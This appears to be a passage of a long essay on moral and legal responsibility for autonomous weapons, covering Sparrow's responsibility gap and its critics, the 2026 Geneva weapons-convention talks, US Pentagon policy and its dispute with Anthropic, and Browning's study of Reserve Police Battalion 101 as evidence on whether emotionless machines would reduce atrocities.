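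In "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow turned this problem into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considered each candidate for blame in the machine's case and rejected them all. His argument depends on five premises.

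1. *War is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.* Sparrow thought this the least we owe our enemies, since otherwise we exterminate them like vermin. **This can be denied.** A well-made missile may go astray because a sound-looking part fails, and we do not usually call a war unjust because nobody deserves blame for that.
2. *It is unfair to blame the programmers.* They may have warned the army about the machine's limits, and they cannot control what it later decides. Sparrow compared them to the parents of grown children. **This can be denied in some cases,** for example if the programmers hid a fault or skimped on testing.
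3. *It is unfair to blame the commander.* The more the machine chooses for itself, the less its acts follow from the commander's orders. **This is the premise that critics most often deny,** because a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon has chosen to take the risk.
4. *It makes no sense to blame the machine.* Punishment has to be something the offender can suffer, and a machine cannot suffer. Few people deny this about present machines.
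5. *There is nobody else to blame.* **This can be denied.** The state might be responsible, or many people might share the blame. Heyns saw the danger in sharing it, which is that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is.

If all five premises are true, it is wrong to send such a machine to war. The argument is valid, but it requires a machine independent enough that the commander is not responsible for the killing, yet not so independent that the machine itself is to blame. Sparrow saw this and compared the robot to a child soldier, who makes real choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them.

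In *Robots and Respect* he qualified his argument about responsibility. He suspected that it depends on a richer kind of autonomy than many weapons have, and he accepted that some weapons in development had no agency and merely carried out their commanders' intentions. A drone that dives at whatever resembles a stored image of a truck seems to be of this sort, because it has no reasons of its own that could weaken the commander's responsibility for the deaths it causes.

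Matthias's version fits today's weapons better, because it requires only that a weapon be unpredictable. But unpredictability comes in degrees, and an army can reduce it by testing the weapon, freezing its software before deployment so that it stops learning, or limiting where it flies. Somebody also has to decide how much unpredictability is acceptable, and that person looks like a candidate for blame.

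Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) makes a legal argument that parallels Sparrow's moral one. It concludes that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would probably escape liability in most cases, though not where someone deliberately used an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. The reasons differ by group. For example, a commander may have been unable to foresee the strike or stop it in time, and American law shields military contractors from many lawsuits.

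Human Rights Watch also considers no-fault compensation, under which victims would have to prove only that they had suffered harm. It argues that compensation doesn't provide accountability, because victims are entitled to see the guilty punished and the threat of punishment deters future crimes. A no-fault fund would pay the farmer's family in the earlier example without establishing that anyone had done wrong.

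A legal gap is easier to close than a moral one, because governments can change the law. Heyns's UN report suggested that states could assign responsibility before a weapon is used, fit it with recorders and review the footage after every lethal strike, or divide liability among the people involved. The report calls a weapon unlawful if its nature makes responsibility impossible. These proposals suggest that Heyns did not consider it settled that autonomous weapons do this, but they would not resolve his objection from dignity.

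John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes a problem that could remain even with a good compensation scheme. When someone suffers a serious wrong, people want a culprit punished, and many philosophers think they are right to. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits. But a robot cannot deserve punishment, and its makers and users often will not deserve a severe penalty, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless enough. Danaher called this mismatch a *retribution gap*.

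One danger is that a court under public pressure will scapegoat someone, for example by convicting a junior operator who had four seconds to stop a machine from killing a family. Another is that courts will correctly acquit everyone and the public will lose faith in the law. Danaher noted that people who already think retribution is a poor reason for punishment could welcome the gap as a chance to move away from it. He did not conclude that governments must ban the machines. His argument supports a ban only for people who believe that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, or who expect the public to keep believing it.

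### What the opponents want governments to ban

Human Rights Watch helped found Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 organisations that wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons. At least 129 countries support negotiating one. *A Hazard to Human Rights* proposes a treaty with three parts: a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, two prohibitions, and rules for all other autonomous weapons.

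One prohibition covers weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, where the worry about responsibility is greatest. The other covers autonomous weapons that target people, and follows more directly from the argument about dignity. It would apply even if a commander supervised the weapon closely, because the weapon would still select people by proxies such as weight, heat or sound. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could remain in service under the rules. Similarly, in *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini would permit full autonomy in some defensive weapons aimed at objects.

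If some of these weapons are permitted, armies may use them beyond the permitted cases, a worry that Human Rights Watch raised in 2015. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say that armies could lawfully fire them at an isolated target in a desert, but even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas. The same could happen with a drone that a treaty allows to hunt only vehicles. Its owner might need only a software update to make it hunt people, and an inspector would see no change from the outside.

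The campaigners want the treaty to bind police forces as well as armies. The duty not to delegate killing that Asaro describes also applies in peacetime, according to the summary of his article in Stop Killer Robots' *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making*. Heyns called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", words that appear in ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). His objection covers more than a ban on autonomy would, since an unmanned system may have a human operator.

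The case is clearest at protests, where demonstrators may wear helmets and gas masks or carry mock weapons as part of their message, and a few people may throw stones while thousands stand peacefully. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could tell the peaceful from the violent, and points out that it could not talk a crowd down as an officer sometimes can. Even if the machine never fired, fear of it might keep people from protesting. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly.

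The proposed treaty covers only weapons, so it leaves out most of the machines now in use. Decision-support systems such as Maven fall outside both prohibitions, although Human Rights Watch warns that they already show many of the same faults. Face-matching software and prison risk scores are not weapons either. The treaty would therefore not help the prisoner in Louisiana whose score rules out parole, even though he could make much the same complaint about dignity as the target of an autonomous drone.

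## The case that the people who deploy a machine can answer for it

Many military lawyers, officials and philosophers regard a machine as a tool, however complicated, and hold that whoever fields it must answer for the results they could have foreseen. If an army knows that its drone software confuses tractors with armoured vehicles and sends the drone out anyway, it is in much the same position as an army that fires inaccurate shells at a village. Those who hold this view accept neither Arkin's hopes for the machines nor a ban on all killing by them.

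This view requires only that somebody behind each use of a machine knew enough about it and could have decided otherwise. Matthias and Sparrow deny that there will always be such a person. The view does not require machines to be more humane than soldiers.

### What existing law already forbids

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, set out the legal version of this case in a 2013 article subtitled "A Reply to the Critics". He separated whether a weapon is unlawful by its nature from whether a particular use of it is unlawful. A weapon is unlawful by nature if nobody can aim it at a military target or limit its effects, or if it causes needless suffering. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers may still pass this test, because an army could use it against tanks in an empty desert or warships far from merchant traffic. A commander who sent the same weapon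 over a town would be carrying out an indiscriminate attack and breaking the law.

Schmitt saw no special difficulty in holding people accountable. A person decides how to program the weapon, and anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is liable for them. A commander who knew of this, or should have known, and did nothing is also liable. A court would judge these human decisions and would not need a theory of machine thought.

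In Schmitt's examples, however, somebody either intended the crime or ignored it. If the army had tested its software honestly, nobody did so in the case of the farmer on the tractor. A soldier who takes every feasible precaution and still makes an honest mistake has usually committed no crime. Schmitt's side can correctly reply that the same is true when a pilot makes the mistake, but this means existing law can apply fully to a machine and still leave nobody guilty of the farmer's death.

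### Philosophers who deny or divide the gap

In "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes Sparrow's premise that it is unfair to blame the commander. Sparrow's premise depends on commanders having no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and Himmelreich argues that they do have control. A commander can control whether a drone kills anyone in a village without steering it, because she can keep it on the ground or send it somewhere else. Himmelreich also defends the more general idea that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

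Sparrow compared programmers to parents, but the comparison works badly for commanders. Parents control whether a child comes into existence, and we do not blame them for what the child does at forty, so control over whether a machine is used may also seem too little to justify blame. But a commander also chooses the hour and the place and can read the test results first. Another difference is that a drone cannot take the blame for what it does, while we stop blaming parents because their grown child can.

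Daniel Tigard's "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) argues that someone can be responsible even when nobody deserves punishment. People hold one another responsible by treating an act as a sign of someone's character, asking for reasons, or responding with anger and penalties. Where one response makes no sense, another may still be appropriate. An officer who was not at fault can still owe the farmer's family an explanation and have a duty to stop using the software. Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to include machines, so he also challenges the premise that a machine cannot be responsible in any sense.

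Sparrow could accept most of this. His complaint was that nobody could fairly be blamed for a serious wrong, and an explanation from a blameless officer does not resolve that complaint. Tigard shows that less accountability is missing than the word "gap" suggests, but the family may care most about the part that is missing, which is someone who can fairly be blamed.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci take the responsibility gap more seriously. In "Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" (2021), they argue that writers have used the term for four problems that can occur separately.

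- **Culpability:** nobody can fairly be blamed for the farmer's death.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot explain why the software chose the tractor, to others or to themselves.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot give a parliament or the public a proper account of what their agency did.
- **Active responsibility:** the engineers and officers do not know what they ought to do to prevent such deaths, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

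Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both those who deny the problem and those who think it has no remedy. They also doubt that one legal or technical fix could close all four gaps. For example, if a rule made the commander liable for every wrongful strike, there would be a culprit, but she still could not explain the strike. Better records might help a parliament without making anyone guilty. Their work counts against Sparrow's argument because it shows that his premise that there is "nobody else to blame" concerns only one of the things we want from the people in charge.

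### When a machine does something nobody foresaw

Suppose a drone passes its software tests and then attacks a school bus because of an odd pattern of shadows on the bus's roof. Engineers know that image recognition sometimes fails on scenes unlike those it learned from, and a commander who launches the drone near a road accepts some risk of such a failure, even though nobody could have predicted that this pattern would cause one. Similarly, a man who lets a vicious dog loose in a park cannot excuse himself by saying that he did not know which child it would bite.

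This is the best reply to Matthias, because a commander who knows she cannot predict a machine has a reason not to release it. Her reason is stronger if the software keeps learning after its tests, because the tests are then no longer good evidence of how it will behave. On the tool view, the launch itself may then be wrong.

This reply does not always leave someone to blame. If the tests were thorough, the known risk tiny and the target important, the commander took a reasonable risk and deserves little or no blame, even though people died. If the manufacturer gave her false accuracy figures, the manufacturer is to blame instead. Defenders of the tool view can accept both results, but they have to give up the stronger claim that somebody is to blame for every wrongful death.

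People may be able to predict roughly how often a machine will err even if they can't predict each error. If a targeting program is wrong once in 1,000 strikes and an army uses it for 10,000, the army should expect about ten wrongful strikes. The officials who approved the program can answer for accepting that rate. The same goes for prison scores, since whoever made Louisiana's score binding could have known that it would keep some people in prison who would never have offended again. But accepting an error rate is different from killing a particular family, and holding officials to account for the rate may not satisfy people who want someone punished for the deaths.

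### Whether existing law is enough

People who share the tool view disagree about whether states need new rules. The United States and Russia argue they do not, for somewhat different reasons. The American government largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war, according to The Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Russia says the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reports. In 2023, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations gave priority to human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different" (quoted by Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

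The ICRC and most states want binding limits. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target, the duration and area of use and the number of strikes, and keep the weapons away from civilians. It would also require a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

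Schmitt's argument does not settle this disagreement. Drivers already have a general duty to take care, but countries also set speed limits, which make a breach much easier to prove. After a strike on a tractor, lawyers could argue for years about whether the commander should have foreseen it, whereas a flight log would show whether the drone had left its permitted area. Binding limits would therefore strengthen the tool view where it is weakest.

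Such limits can be blunt. A 30-minute limit might forbid a safe two-hour patrol over open sea and permit a reckless ten-minute one over a market. Governments that ignore the present law might ignore the limits too, and outsiders would have trouble inspecting the software. These are reasons to draft the limits carefully, and perhaps to set them differently for sea and land, but they do not show that a general duty of care would work better without them.

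Governments have options short of a treaty. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, describes policymakers who see value in political declarations or in guidance on how existing law applies. Others fear that a modest agreement would end the chance of a stronger one. Recent experience with voluntary commitments is discouraging. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Hiebert reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit in the series, in Spain, signed the follow-up, and that the United States, Russia, China and Israel were among those that refused.

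### What meaningful human control would require

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The phrase is appealing largely because it is vague enough for governments that disagree on much else to support it. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely by setting out two conditions.

The first condition, *tracking*, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If a commander wants to spare surrendering soldiers but the drone cannot detect surrender, the system fails this condition. The second, *tracing*, requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the machine can do and their own responsibility for using it.

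These conditions do not require a human to approve every shot. A ship's defensive gun could meet them if its crew understood it and used it only where no airliner might pass. An officer who approves targets all day without knowing how the software found them would probably fail the second condition, even though a person makes every decision.

The limits on time and area also have a simple mathematical basis. Let *r* be the number of civilian vehicles that enter the search area each hour, *t* the hours the weapon is active and *p* the chance that the software mistakes one of them for a target. The expected number of false positives is

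*r* × *t* × *p*.

With two vehicles an hour, a one-hour mission and an error rate of 1 in 50, the expected number of false positives is 0.04, or about one in every 25 missions. If the commander instead sends a group of drones for 24 hours over an area with ten times the traffic, the expected number rises to 20 × 24 × 0.02, or 9.6. The software is as accurate as before, but the commander's choices have made a serious mistake almost certain.

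To use this formula, the commander needs a believable value for *p*, based on tests in similar terrain and weather that show what the software tends to confuse with a target. She also needs recent information about civilian traffic to estimate *r*. The weapon must stop at its boundary and when its time runs out. Engineers have to test it again after any update that could change what it attacks, and the army has to record who authorised each mission and what the sensors detected.

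Supervision is harder to guarantee. Autonomy is often most useful where jamming cuts the radio link, as in Ukraine, and without that link nobody can call the weapon off. An army could address this by using the weapon only for short flights over areas the army has just checked. If it lets the weapon search for targets for long periods without a link, it is hard to see how anyone could meaningfully control it.

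### The November 2026 conference

States had a chance to start writing such limits into law at the Geneva review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that 50 states, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, called on 22 October for a strict mandate. Under the Irish-led group's plan, experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year.

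The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, describes the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority supported a proposal early on to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening other delegations had challenged all of its operative parts. Supporters then settled for "an instrument" instead of a "protocol". At about two on Saturday morning they were still proposing to "negotiate" one that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been dropped.

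The conference ended on the morning of 21 November with a two-year mandate to draft a text, leaving its legal form open. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

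During the conference the campaign counted 98 states as supporting binding rules or being open to negotiating them, Jurist reports. Being open to negotiation is a weak commitment, so some of these states may not be ready to sign a treaty. Still, many states wanted more than the conference could give them, and Løvold concludes that they will have to seek it elsewhere. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, writing treaties without the largest military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind the United States and Russia only if they joined it.

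### American policy on autonomous weapons

If each state sets its own controls, the American ones matter a great deal. The main document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise the required judgement before launch, so a weapon that finds its own target can meet the standard.

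The 2023 version still contains much of what the tool view needs. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or get further instructions. People who authorise or operate it must use appropriate care and obey the law of war. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

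Since then, American leaders have put more weight on speed. In a January 2026 memo on AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to its use and foresaw AI agents helping with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", Hiebert reports. Hegseth also wanted AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". In June, President Trump signed a memorandum that sped up adoption further and told Hegseth to update the policy on autonomous weapons (Constantin (2026), *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions needed updating because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare under a four-star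 officer, intended to help an acquisition system that could not keep up with the technology (Oliverio (2026), *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

Buying weapons faster need not weaken accountability, because some of the barriers that slow it down are only paperwork. But if officials came to treat realistic testing as another such barrier, commanders would know less about the weapons they launch, and it would be harder to say afterwards what they should have foreseen.

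### Can a supplier limit how an army uses its machine?

The companies that make the software may also want a say in its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government said it could accept no restrictions, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence work. Within hours, American forces reportedly used Claude for operations in Iran, because it was part of the Maven system.

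On the tool view, commanders must answer for what a tool does, so the Pentagon has a respectable argument for refusing one that its maker could switch off or alter during an operation. Trump's June memorandum requires suppliers to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on. However, permitting "any lawful use" restricts an army only as far as the law does, and states have just failed to agree on what the law should be.

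Hiebert writes that Anthropic said it would not license Claude for fully autonomous weapons until the models could be relied on not to hit civilians or friendly soldiers. An army that ignored such a warning could hardly call the resulting deaths unforeseeable. Sparrow thought that programmers who warn an army about a machine's limits escape blame, but the same warning makes it easier to blame the people who use the machine anyway.

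Courts have split over the Pentagon's response. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order blocks the penalties but lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude (Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing national-security work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at saboteurs and hostile states, not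 at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has found other suppliers. OpenAI made a deal on the day of the February designation, but set its own limit that the military may use its models only through the cloud. The company's national security chief argued that this keeps the models out of autonomous weapons, because those have to run their software on board. The limit would rule out a drone that carries an OpenAI model and searches for targets without a data link, but planners could still use a model in the cloud to choose the drone's targets before launch. By September the Pentagon had moved about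 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to its chief technology officer.

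## Does removing emotion remove the harm?

Arkin's case assumes that soldiers, police officers and guards abuse their power mainly because they are frightened or angry. The 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq gives this some support. But people also do harm calmly, because they are following orders or have the facts wrong.

A guard who beats a prisoner over an insult acts in rage, which a machine in his place would not feel. But a soldier who shoots hostages because his government has ordered reprisals may feel no anger, and a machine with the same orders would shoot them too. An officer who mistakes a phone for a gun might have seen it properly if he had been calm. Removing fear would therefore prevent some mistakes, but it would not stop software from mistaking a puddle for a vehicle.

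Arkin himself lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, which he takes from the writer Hugo Slim. They include revenge and the lust for power, but also less emotional motives, such as forcing a population to comply, gaining a strategic advantage, looting, and removing civilians who might later take up arms. A person with any of these motives can use a machine that has none of them. For example, a general who wants a valley emptied for strategic reasons can send robots to do it.

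### Frenzy and policy

The historian Christopher Browning (2024) sorts wartime atrocities in a similar way in *Ordinary Men*, first published in 1992. In what he calls "battlefield frenzy", soldiers who have grown used to killing and are bitter about their own losses take revenge when they get the chance. His examples include the Japanese rampage through Manila and the American massacre at My Lai in Vietnam. Commanders often tolerated such killings, but the killings were not government policy. He distinguishes them from "atrocity by policy". In Yugoslavia, for example, German forces followed a procedure of shooting 100 civilians for every German soldier that partisans killed.

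Some cases belong partly to both groups. At My Lai, Lieutenant William Calley ordered his men to shoot villagers, so a robot that felt no anger but followed Calley's orders might have shot them too.

Policy can also kill on a scale that outbreaks of rage rarely reach. Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, points out that 75 to 80% of all victims of the Holocaust were still alive in mid-March 1942, but eleven months later 75 to 80% of all victims were dead. Killing at that speed took planning, trains and many men, some of them ordinary policemen.

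### Reserve Police Battalion 101

About 500 men served in Reserve Police Battalion 101. Most of the rank and file were working men from Hamburg, with an average age of 39, whom the army considered too old for the front. Few had ever seen combat. Browning reconstructed what they did from interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s.

On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered them at the Polish village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. With tears in his eyes, he told them that the young men were to go to a labour camp and that the battalion had to shoot everyone else. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others followed. During the day, more men avoided killing by asking a sergeant for other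 work, loitering by the trucks or deliberately firing past their victims. The rest kept shooting until dusk, by which time the battalion had killed about 1,500 women, children and old people at point-blank range.

Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the battalion did not become killers, which would be 50 to 100 men. The rest were not in a frenzy. Almost all of them felt horror and disgust at what they were doing, at least at first, and many drank heavily to get through it. Later killings came more easily. Browning concludes that the men's brutality was an effect of the killing, not its cause.

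Browning considers several explanations for why the men took part. Fear of punishment is a poor one. In 45 years of trials, no defendant could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had brought the dire punishment defendants claimed was inevitable. A lieutenant who openly refused to take part at Józefów got a transfer home and later a promotion. Career ambition explains more, since two of the men who refused said they had civilian livelihoods to go back to and did not need to please their superiors. Browning gives particular weight to conformity. The battalion had to shoot even if an individual did not, so a man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades and risked looking like a coward.

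The men needed the fear of looking like cowards, or ambition, or drink, to overcome their disgust. A machine with the same orders would not have that fear, but it would also have no disgust to overcome.

### Hatred or conformity

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied many of the same records and thought Browning had misread the killers. At a Washington symposium, published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), he argued that the men killed willingly because they shared a belief, widespread in Germany, that Jews were evil and dangerous. He argued that peer pressure could not explain why they were so cruel, or why they displayed photographs of the killings and ordered copies. One member of the battalion testified that "so many volunteered that some had to be left behind".

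Browning replied that German hatred of Jews was real but not a sufficient explanation. A Jewish survivor who worked undercover as an interpreter for the German police in the town of Mir said that three of the 13 policemen there consistently stayed away from operations against Jews, and that nobody seemed to bother them. Battalion 101 also included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. One German witness remembered them as present at every action. Two of them later wrote memoirs that described many kinds of resistance to the Germans but never mentioned refusing to kill Jews. This suggests that the Luxembourgers took part in the killings, but the evidence is only one witness's memory and an omission from two memoirs.

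Replacing the killers with unemotional machines would not have saved the people of Józefów on either account. If Browning is right, most of the killers did what their group expected, and a machine would also have done as it was set to do. If Goldhagen is right, they killed out of hatred, but the government that gave the orders shared that hatred and could have used machines to act on it.

Some of Goldhagen's evidence does favour machines. In the last weeks of the war, guards marched about 580 Jewish women from a camp at Helmbrechts. On the second day, an aide to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the guards to stop killing and to treat the prisoners well. The guards went on torturing the women, and 275 of the prisoners died at their hands. An obedient machine would have stopped, so replacing subordinates with machines could save many lives where the subordinates are crueller than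 their orders.

The same question applies to prisons. Browning compares the battalion with Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment, in which psychologically normal volunteers played guards and prisoners. Within six days about a third of the 11 guards had become cruel, others stuck to the rules, and two did prisoners small favours. Later researchers found that Zimbardo's team had coached the guards to be tough. If so, the experiment is weak evidence that power alone makes people cruel and better evidence that people will be cruel when someone in charge encourages it. A robot guard would apply any humiliations the prison's managers had approved, though it would not invent its own.

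### What feeling prevents

The men of Battalion 101 also showed mercy, mostly when nobody was watching. During later round-ups, some disobeyed standing orders by not shooting infants or people in hiding. Most had avoided shooting infants at Józefów too. This saved few lives, because other men usually killed those who had been spared.

Soldiers in ordinary battles may also avoid killing. In *Killing Made Easy*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey cites the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who interviewed infantrymen after battles in the Second World War and claimed that only 15 to 20% of riflemen had fired their weapons. Critics have attacked Marshall's methods, and the figure may be wrong, but Sharkey thinks other evidence shows that many soldiers are unwilling to kill. In the First World War, for instance, one British lieutenant walked along his trench hitting his men on the backside with his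 sword to stop them firing into the air. Arkin also cites Marshall's research, but he treats the soldiers' lack of "offensive spirit" as a human failing. Both readings could be true, because a soldier who will not fire may fail to protect his comrades and may also spare someone who did not need to die.

The philosopher Michael Walzer collected cases of this kind in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The man looked to him like a fellow creature, no longer like a Fascist. In the First World War, Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath, disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, and handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German dead. Both men were lawful targets, and Walzer did not think killing them would be a crime.

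Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, opens *Army of None* (2018) with a case from Afghanistan. A girl of about five or six walked a slow circle around his sniper team with two goats, and the soldiers later realised she had been reporting their position by radio. Taliban fighters soon arrived and a gunfight followed. Scharre writes that the laws of war would have allowed his team to shoot her, because she was taking part in the fighting. None of them considered it, he writes, but a robot built to follow the law exactly might have fired.

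Pity, however, can be as partial as hatred. One policeman at Józefów shot his first victim but asked to stop after discovering that his second was a German Jew, a mother from Kassel who was there with her daughter. People find it easier to pity those who resemble them, so relying on a soldier's mercy may leave foreigners and minorities with less protection.

Distance weakens pity too. Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s tested how far volunteers would go when a scientist told them to give another person electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. *Ordinary Men* summarises the results:

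| Situation | Volunteers who obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| Heard the victim | About two-thirds |
| Saw and heard the victim | 40% |
| Had to force the victim's hand onto the plate | 30% |
| Did a supporting task while someone else gave the shocks | Nearly all |

Sharkey argues that weapons designers have spent centuries increasing the distance between fighters, which reduces both the fear of dying and the reluctance to kill. Autonomous weapons continue this trend. The person who activates one neither sees the victim nor pulls a trigger, and so is closer to the participants in Milgram's experiments who assisted while someone else gave the shocks than to those who had to force the victim's hand onto the shock plate.

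### Machines that always obey

An order to do something terrible normally has to pass through many people, any of whom may balk. Trapp had to give his men a speech, in which he reminded them that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany, presumably to make them angry enough to carry out the order, or at least less ashamed of doing so. A commander of obedient machines does not need to persuade anyone. The machines have no malice of their own, but they carry out a malicious order in full.

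This matters most when a government uses its forces against its own people. On 26 February 1917, by the old Russian calendar, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired into crowds in Petrograd. The next morning they refused to go out again and killed their commander. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers in the city had joined the revolt, and within days the Tsar had abdicated.

Refusals spread in this way partly because people watch one another. When Milgram placed volunteers among actors who refused to continue, 90% of the volunteers stopped too. Robots running the same software will not start refusing because other robots have. A ruler with armed machines may need the cooperation of only the people who run and repair them, instead of having to keep thousands of soldiers willing to shoot.

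Defenders of the machines can reply that human refusal is rare and often changes nothing. At Józefów at least 80% of the men took part, and Browning concludes that Trapp's offer "did not matter", because the battalion still killed the people it was ordered to kill. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, a court martial sent him to prison, and his army took part in the massacre without him.

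They can add that engineers could write refusal in as a rule. Arkin's ethical governor is designed to refuse, and fear of looking like a coward to comrades would not affect it. A robot at Józefów with a working ban on shooting unarmed people would have refused every time, while most of the men who felt disgust fired anyway. A rule against shooting young children would also have protected Scharre's girl. Nobody would think to write a rule for a man holding up his trousers, as Orwell's soldier was, but a general ban on shooting anyone who poses no immediate threat would cover both him and Graves's bather. Armies may not want that rule, since it would protect many enemies whom the law lets them kill.

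This works well against cruelty by soldiers and junior officers, who cannot rewrite the software, but poorly against cruelty by a government that can. The regime that ordered the killing at Józefów would also have written the robots' rules. A legislature could require an outside body to approve every change, but a ruler who is prepared to shoot demonstrators may ignore that requirement. Even a democratic government may resist limits that someone else has placed on its machines, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates.

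### Armed officers and angry suspects

Arkin's argument about fear concerns the person holding the weapon. The emotions of the person facing it can also turn an encounter violent, even if the officer stays calm.

*The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, by Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, gives some evidence of this from a randomised controlled trial of Tasers (electric-shock weapons) in the City of London, the capital's small financial district. According to The Independent's *Police officers armed with Tasers more likely to be attacked*, the researchers assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 frontline shifts between June 2016 and June 2017, and compared these with shifts on which nobody carried one. Officers with Tasers used force 48% more often, and unarmed colleagues who accompanied them used it 19% more often.

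Very little of the extra force came from the Tasers. The University of Cambridge reported that officers drew them nine times in the whole year and fired them twice. The researchers attribute the increase to a "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. They think suspects became more hostile and officers responded with more force of every kind.

The evidence on assaults is much weaker than the evidence on use of force because it draws on far fewer incidents. Officers were assaulted six times on Taser shifts and three times on the others, and the researchers consider this doubling significant. But if Tasers made no difference and the two kinds of shift were equally common, nine assaults would still split at least that unevenly about half the time. The Police Federation, which represents officers, also objected that the City force is small and unusual, with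 fewer than 700 officers (as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*). Other police forces might get different results, even on use of force.

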